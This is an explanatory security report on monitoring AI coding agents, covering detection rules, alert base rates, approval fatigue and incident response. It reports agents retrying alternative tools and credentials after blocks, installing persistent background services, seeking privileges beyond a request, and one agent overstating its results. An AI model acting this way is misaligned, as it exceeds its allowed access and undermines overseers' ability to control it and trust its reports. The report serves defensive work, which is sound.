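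On 23 July, sessions ran with an option that lets Claude Code skip permission requests. A shell under Claude Code repeatedly requested a login page at a public tunnel address until it got a response. It then sent a user name and password and retrieved a summary of spending figures. The password was in the command line, so the monitor's log also contained it.

The session also started a Cloudflare quick tunnel, a free service that gives a program on a laptop a temporary public web address. It then installed several LaunchAgents, settings files that tell macOS to start programs in the background, including one for a watchdog that ran every 60 seconds. After loading the watchdog, the session checked that the login page still responded through the tunnel. Another command looked for related processes, which is consistent with checking whether the service was still running.

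Four of Elastic's rules each detected part of the sequence, but none covered all of it. Two detected connections to suspicious web services or domains, one detected the search for processes, and one detected an AI tool installing something that would survive a restart. Two investigations led analysts to the machine, one starting from a domain's poor reputation and the other from a group of alerts about behaviour.

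The events were linked mainly by process ancestry, since the shells that logged in, opened the tunnel and wrote the LaunchAgents all descended from Claude Code. The same kinds of tunnel address also appeared at several stages, and the LaunchAgents had related names, such as "server", "tunnel" and "watchdog".

The second tunnel program, ngrok, first appeared under a shell and later also under launchd, the macOS process that starts background programs. When launchd starts a process from a LaunchAgent, Claude Code is no longer among that process's ancestors, so the lineage does not link the two. An analyst can still link them by finding which process wrote the LaunchAgent's settings file, if the monitor records file changes as well as process starts.

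Elastic's four-step lineage rule would have done little to help rebuild the sequence. It searches nine minutes at a time, and the alert about surviving a restart, arguably the most serious of the set, is one of nine alerts that the current version excludes.

Elastic leaves open whether the developer had built a dashboard with the agent's help and wanted to reach it from elsewhere, or someone was using the session to gain access that the owner had not approved. Repeated requests to a login page could be malware contacting its controller or a script waiting for a server to start. A Russian status message that initially looked suspicious meant only "check". Antivirus services flag the tunnel providers' domains because attackers use them, but many developers use them too.

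The monitor did not capture the arguments of the Cloudflare command, and the version Elastic published is a reconstruction based on what such a command normally looks like. The connection to Cloudflare's service was recorded, but the local port, and therefore the application that the tunnel exposed, is an inference.

The details fit a private dashboard fairly well, since the session kept checking and maintaining the same service, but an intruder with the developer's password could have left much the same trail. It would help to know what the user asked the agent to do and who owned the tunnel accounts, but Elastic's account relies on records from the machine and includes neither. Even if the purpose was innocent, the session had put an internal application on the internet with a password that anyone reading the process log could find. Elastic therefore recommends keeping such alerts at high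 severity without calling this case a confirmed intrusion.

### Google's detectors for hosted agents

Cloud providers can also build monitoring into the services they offer for running agents. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview* describes detectors for agents on its Agent Runtime service. Nearly all of these detectors are in Preview, Google's label for features it has not yet fully released.

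A watcher process collects events while the agent runs. Google's service analyses them in memory and keeps the data only if it finds an incident. It also uses a language-analysis model to evaluate the content of Bash and Python scripts.

| Pattern | What Google's detectors report |
|---|---|
| Remote shell | Standard input that leads to a remote socket; a shell started by a program that does not normally start one; certain networking tools |
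| Network reconnaissance | Signs of port scanning in the agent's logs; known tools for exploring a system |
| Privilege escalation | Attempts to exploit two known flaws in sudo and one in Polkit, another program that grants higher rights; known container escape methods |

The detectors for sudo and Polkit match only attempts to exploit particular flaws, one of which does not affect sudo 1.8.28 or later. They do not report an agent that uses a permissive sudo rule for something its user never requested, because that exploits no flaw.

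The port-scan detector reads the agent's log output instead of its system calls, so it can only detect scans that leave traces in that output. It covers scans of many hosts or many ports, and Google classifies the findings as low severity by default. Nothing in the list is specific to packet capture.

The watcher can take up to a minute to start, so a short task could finish before monitoring begins. Network restrictions and limited privileges apply from the start, so they are better protection during that first minute.

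Google Cloud gives no recall or false-positive rate for any of these detectors, so an organisation that wants to rely on them would have to test them itself, on authorised examples of each pattern and a few weeks of the agents' normal work.

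## How to read an alert: legitimate work, base rates and response

Coding agents already trigger rules that security companies wrote to catch human intruders. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* covers seven days of detections in June 2026 from the company's behavioural engine on customers' Windows machines, for processes started by agents such as Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. Some rules block the activity, while others only record it. The table breaks the detections down by ATT&CK tactic, counted by machine.

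| Tactic | Share of blocking detections | Share of silent detections |
|---|---|---|
| Credential access | 56.2% | 10% or less |
| Execution | 28.8% | 11.1% |
| Evasion | 4.1% or less | 38.5% |
| Command and control | 4.1% or less | 34.0% |

Command and control is the closest of these to a remote shell. Sophos attributes the silent detections to network calls, child processes and command lines that resemble an attacker's. Its discussion does not single out reverse shells, port scans or privilege escalation.

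The most common credential rule blocks programs that decrypt the passwords and cookies saved in a browser. It triggered when Claude Code used GStack, a popular set of add-on skills for agents, to control a browser. Sophos considers this activity almost certainly harmless but thinks blocking it was right. In another session that looked worse, Claude Code closed the running browser, ran a script that read the browser's credential store and listed the passwords saved in Windows, all with permission requests switched off.

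In a third example, Codex tried to download a Python installer from the official site with a built-in Windows tool that attackers often misuse. When Sophos blocked the tool, Codex tried variations for ten minutes and then switched to a second tool, which Sophos also blocked. Changing methods after a block used to be good evidence of a live intruder, but Sophos now sees harmless agents do it routinely.

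Sophos publishes percentages without totals. The blocking figures are consistent with a count of only 73 machines, but also with larger counts. Sophos does not report how many machines ran agents without an alert, so nobody can calculate a false-positive rate from this data. The Hacker News (2026) calls the data "a narrow window on one vendor's fleet".

Sophos' *Fake AI, real malware* reviewed 86 cases from the year to 29 June 2026 that the company's analysts had tagged as involving AI. It confirmed 34 as hostile. Another 25 were harmless developer tools that had set off detections, and 27 mentioned AI only incidentally. Most of the hostile cases involved fake AI software that people had installed, so the review is weak evidence of how often an alert triggered by a real agent is serious.

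### From error rates to the probability of danger

How much an alert means depends on how common dangerous commands are. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that false alarms limit a detector's usefulness more than missed attacks do, which people tend to overlook when the thing they are looking for is rare. In an example from Axelsson (2000), a disease affects one person in 10,000 and a test for it is 99 per cent accurate. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1 per cent chance of having the disease, because there are so many healthy people that false positives far outnumber true ones. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found that the field still lacked a clear understanding of how low a false-alarm rate needs to be.

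Bayes' rule gives the probability directly. Let D mean that a command is dangerous and A that the detector flags it:

P(D | A) = P(A | D) × P(D) / [P(A | D) × P(D) + P(A | not D) × P(not D)]

Here P(A | D) is the detector's recall, P(A | not D) is its false-positive rate, and P(D) is the base rate, the share of all commands that are dangerous. The result, P(D | A), is the precision.

In the main test, *CARE*'s guard had a recall of 75.91 per cent and a false-positive rate of 0.91 per cent. *CARE* applies these rates to 10,000 commands, of which it assumes 1 per cent are dangerous. The guard would catch about 76 of the 100 dangerous commands, miss about 24 and flag about 90 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Its precision would therefore be 76 / (76 + 90), or about 46 per cent.

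If only 0.1 per cent of commands are dangerous, 10,000 commands include 10 dangerous ones. The same guard catches about 8 of them and still flags about 91 harmless commands, so its precision falls to about 8 per cent.

The false-positive rate is also uncertain, because it comes from 3 errors on 329 harmless commands. A 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 0.3 to 2.6 per cent, which makes a large difference to an analyst's workload:

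| Dangerous commands | False-positive rate | Dangerous commands flagged | Harmless commands flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% | 76 | 30 | 72% |
| 1% | 0.91% | 76 | 90 | 46% |
| 1% | 2.6% | 76 | 257 | 23% |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 8 | 30 | 20% |
| 0.1% | 0.91% | 8 | 91 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 2.6% | 8 | 260 | 3% |

On other collections of commands, CARE's false-positive rate was between 8 and 13 per cent. If 1 per cent of commands were dangerous and CARE performed as it did on the unfamiliar GTFOBins programs, only about 4 per cent of its alerts would be correct. That share may be higher in ordinary work, because the researchers chose about three in ten of the harmless commands for their resemblance to dangerous ones.

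The base rate is the hardest number to find. *CARE* uses 1 per cent only as an illustration and says that public collections cannot supply the real figure. An organisation could estimate its own rate by having analysts label a random sample of its agents' commands, including those that raised no alert, but the sample would need to be large if dangerous commands are rare.

If 1 per cent of all commands are dangerous, about one in 400 of those that pass the guard is still dangerous.

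### What context adds

An analyst often has information that the guard lacked. Suppose the 166 flagged commands in the 1 per cent example all open outbound connections, and that 60 per cent of the harmless ones but only 5 per cent of the dangerous ones connect to an address on the organisation's approved list. Both percentages are invented for illustration.

About 54 harmless and 4 dangerous commands then go to approved addresses, so an alert for an approved address has about a 7 per cent chance of being serious. Of the other 108 alerts, 72 are for dangerous commands, or about 67 per cent, so checking the destination separates mostly false alarms from mostly real ones.

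Other facts can help in the same way, although each leaves something open:

| Context | Lowers the probability of danger | Raises it | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's request | It names the action and the target | It concerns an unrelated task | Whether the user had authority to ask |
| Authorised targets | The address and time fall within a written permission | The agent has gone outside the range | What else the agent did in the same session |
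| Destination | An approved service and account | An unknown machine | Who controls an account at an approved service |
| Process lineage | A known agent working in its usual project | A server where nobody runs agents | Whether someone has hijacked the agent |
| Sequence | A failed connection, then one check of the port | An untrusted file, then an outbound shell, then a search for root privileges | Whether the earlier event caused the later one |

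A user's request for a command shows that they wanted it run, but not that they knew everything it would do. Wu and colleagues, who developed Caper, describe a user who told an agent to deploy a project by running a particular tool. The agent did so, but the tool also overwrote the project's source code.

To reduce false alarms, Sophos suggests applying some rules differently to known agents. According to The Hacker News, a defender can narrow execution rules by the agent's parent process, its working directory or the reputation of the download site, but should keep the rules on stored credentials. Parent process alone is a poor basis for an exception, because an agent following planted instructions has the same parent as one doing its job. It is safer to also require the project's own directory and an approved download site.

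A sequence may be dangerous even if every step is allowed. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes an approval screen for such cases. The screen links the proposed action to earlier ones and shows what they would achieve together, whereas an ordinary log only lists actions by time. The order of events also helps an analyst rule out explanations. If an outbound connection opened before the agent read a suspicious file, the file did not cause the connection.

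### Why two alerts may count as one

A further alert may not be independent confirmation of the first. If a second guard has the same error rates as CARE and the two make their mistakes independently, both will flag about 58 of the 100 dangerous commands and only about one of the 9,900 harmless ones. A command that both flag is then almost 99 per cent likely to be dangerous.

But two guards that look for the same words in a command will tend to make the same mistakes. If the second guard flags exactly the same commands as the first, the probability that an alert is correct stays at 46 per cent. In an intermediate case, the second guard might repeat 70 of the 76 correct alerts and 45 of the 90 false ones, which gives 70 / 115, or about 61 per cent.

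The correct calculation multiplies the odds, meaning the probability of danger divided by the probability of no danger, by one ratio for each alert. For alerts A and B it is:

odds after both = odds before × [P(A | D) / P(A | not D)] × [P(B | A, D) / P(B | A, not D)]

The last ratio is based on how often B occurs among commands that have already set off A. Replacing it with B's overall rates is correct only if A and B are independent once the command's true label is known. Two rules that react to the same scanning tool clearly are not. A firewall record of the connection and a process record of the redirected shell come from different sources, but even they are not fully independent, since one authorised penetration test would produce both.

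A defender can estimate the last ratio from past investigations by counting how often the two alerts occurred together in real attacks and in false alarms. If there are too few cases, it is safer to treat alerts produced by one command as a single piece of evidence.

A rule that waits for several alerts brings a different risk, because it can delay the response to a single serious one. *The Price of Correlated Tests* (2026), which analyses the tests a model must pass before release, reserves rules of the form "pass at least so many of these tests" for noisy tests of one common property. Each mandatory requirement needs a separate check. Similarly, an organisation may reasonably wait for a second sign before investigating a failed connection, but a shell connected to an unknown outside machine justifies action by itself.

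### Three alerts and three responses

The following cases involve a port scan, a request for root privileges and a remote shell. In each, the context matters more than the alert's category.

| | Authorised scan | Sudo during installation | Outbound shell |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's task | Check 40 servers on a test network | Install a library for a project | Review a repository from an unknown author |
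| Alert | Connections to many hosts and ports | The agent asks to run an installer as root | A shell's input and output lead to an unlisted outside address |
| Known context | Written permission covers these servers this morning | Nothing in the task mentions root | The agent read the repository's setup instructions just before |
| Response | Allow | Ask | Stop and preserve evidence |

The analyst compares the scan's addresses, time and account with the permission, and checks that the scanning process belongs to the right agent session. If everything matches, the scan can continue. An exception for the rest of the morning should cover only these servers and this account, and should expire with the permission. Turning off the scan rule for the whole machine would also hide a later scan that nobody authorised. If the agent moves to a server that isn't on the list, it should pause, even if that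 server belongs to the same company.

The sudo request may be legitimate, because installing software for all users of a machine normally requires root. But installing a library for one project usually does not, and the agent may have hit a permission error and requested more rights. Anthropic describes an internal case in which someone asked Claude for read-only access to billing data and Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control.

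The command should not run until the user or administrator knows which package needs root, where it comes from and what it would change. If the answers make sense, they can approve that one command. Otherwise the agent can try to install the library inside the project without root. If the command has already run, the administrator should look for new setuid files and sudo rules.

Keeping the harness log from installations also helps. In two investigations, Sophos confirmed that a malicious package or plugin had run but could not determine whether a person or an agent had installed it.

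**The outbound shell.** Reviewing source code does not require giving an outside machine a shell, so the base rate of false alarms offers little comfort here. An authorised security test remains possible, and someone can check for one after the connection is closed. A short, unnecessary interruption costs much less than leaving an intruder connected. A reasonable order of work is:

1. *Cut the machine off from the network.* This has to include connections that are already open, because many firewalls continue to pass their traffic after a rule changes.
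2. *Pause the agent and the suspicious processes.* A paused process keeps its memory and open connections for investigators, while ending it destroys them. If the machine is virtual, its current state can be saved as a snapshot.
3. *Copy the records to another machine.* These include the harness log, the exact version of the repository, and the process and network logs. An intruder with the user's rights may be able to change any that are in the user's home directory.
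4. *Replace passwords and access keys.* The responder should do this from a different machine and include every credential that the agent's account could read.
5. *Look for what remains.* Startup programs, scheduled jobs, new sudo rules and text in the agent's long-term memory can all outlast the session. Other machines where an agent opened the same repository need checking too.

Deleting the container straight away would end the connection but might also destroy the planted file and the shell's history. The decision is less urgent if the outbound network restrictions that NVIDIA recommends are already in place.

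### When a person has to decide

The second case depends on a person reading the request, and there is considerable evidence that people often do not. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission requests. That figure alone is weak evidence that users skip reading them, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99 per cent if only 1 per cent of the commands were dangerous.

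Anthropic's experiment with planted commands is better evidence. Most testers approved a clearly dangerous command. They caught only six commands that the automatic judge had allowed, so using both would have raised the number caught from 937 to just 943 of 1,053. Even early in a session, testers refused only about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands, so fatigue was only part of the problem.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61 per cent still often approved at least one type of agent action without a close look. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than others, perhaps because heavy users both hear of more incidents and face more requests. The survey relied on volunteers' own reports and was not a representative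 sample, but it gives little reason to expect warnings alone to make people more careful.

Smaller studies suggest the same. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read permission requests carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to make the requests go away. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver, so a system should not treat it as evidence that the user wants the same action approved in future. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites an evaluation with simulated users, which found that a broader rule may also be wrong for the next case.

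Part of the problem is that approval requests can show the user too little. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of file problems involving agents. In 80, the user had enabled automatic approval, and in 31, the approval request showed a command but not its effect on files. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that a one-line command is the most common form of request in commercial products and gives the user the least information.

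People still have information that an automatic judge lacks. A user knows whether they asked for a scan, and a system's owner knows whether an outside tester has permission. Approval requests are therefore more useful when they are rare and concern something the person knows. "Did you authorise a scan of these 40 servers until noon?" is easier to answer well than "Allow this command?" Anthropic also recommends that people review actions on important production systems.

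Requests for root or for access to other people's systems should go to whoever is responsible for those systems, who may not be the person who gave the agent its task. An employee who uses an agent to attack the company's network would approve every step.

### Blocked attempts and the agent's account of them

A block prevents one action but leaves its cause in place. If a planted instruction led to the command, the file containing that instruction is still there, and another agent may read it later. The agent may also try a different method, as Codex did in Sophos's example. *Let the Agent Do It?* describes this behavior as part of agents' design.

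*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) gives an example from a test with a simulated calendar service. An agent running a DeepSeek model tried to use a purge function it had found in an operations document. A gate in front of the service refused the request seven times as the agent tried every credential it could find, including an administrator's token from a backup file. The gate logged all seven attempts, but the service's log contained none because the requests never reached it. A defender who read only the service's log would not have known that an agent had found and used the administrator's token.

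After a block, an analyst should at least check what the agent had read, which credentials it had touched and what it did next. Not every block needs a full investigation, since more than half of CARE's alerts in the calculation above concern harmless commands. A blocked file copy may take a minute to clear. If the agent made repeated attempts with different credentials, or tried to open an outbound shell, the analyst should preserve evidence just as they would after a successful attack. Anthropic's auto mode stops the agent and asks the user to step in after three refusals in a row or 20 in one session.

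Asking the agent why it issued the command can save time, but its answer is weak evidence. If the agent followed a planted instruction, the same model writes the explanation, and the attacker may have told it to keep the instruction secret. Even without an attacker, the explanation may be wrong. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, one agent's final report claimed more than hidden tests of its work supported, but the agent with the seven refused requests reported them accurately.

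Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from its automatic judge for a related reason. In the company's tests, a version of the judge that also received the agent's messages and tool outputs was worse at recognising actions that went beyond the user's wishes. Anthropic suspects that the longer record was harder to read and let the agent's framing influence the decision.

An analyst can use the agent's explanation as a lead and check it against records that the agent did not write. If the agent says it ran a script because it was following a setup guide, the analyst can open the version of the guide that the agent read, find the script and compare what it does with the process log.
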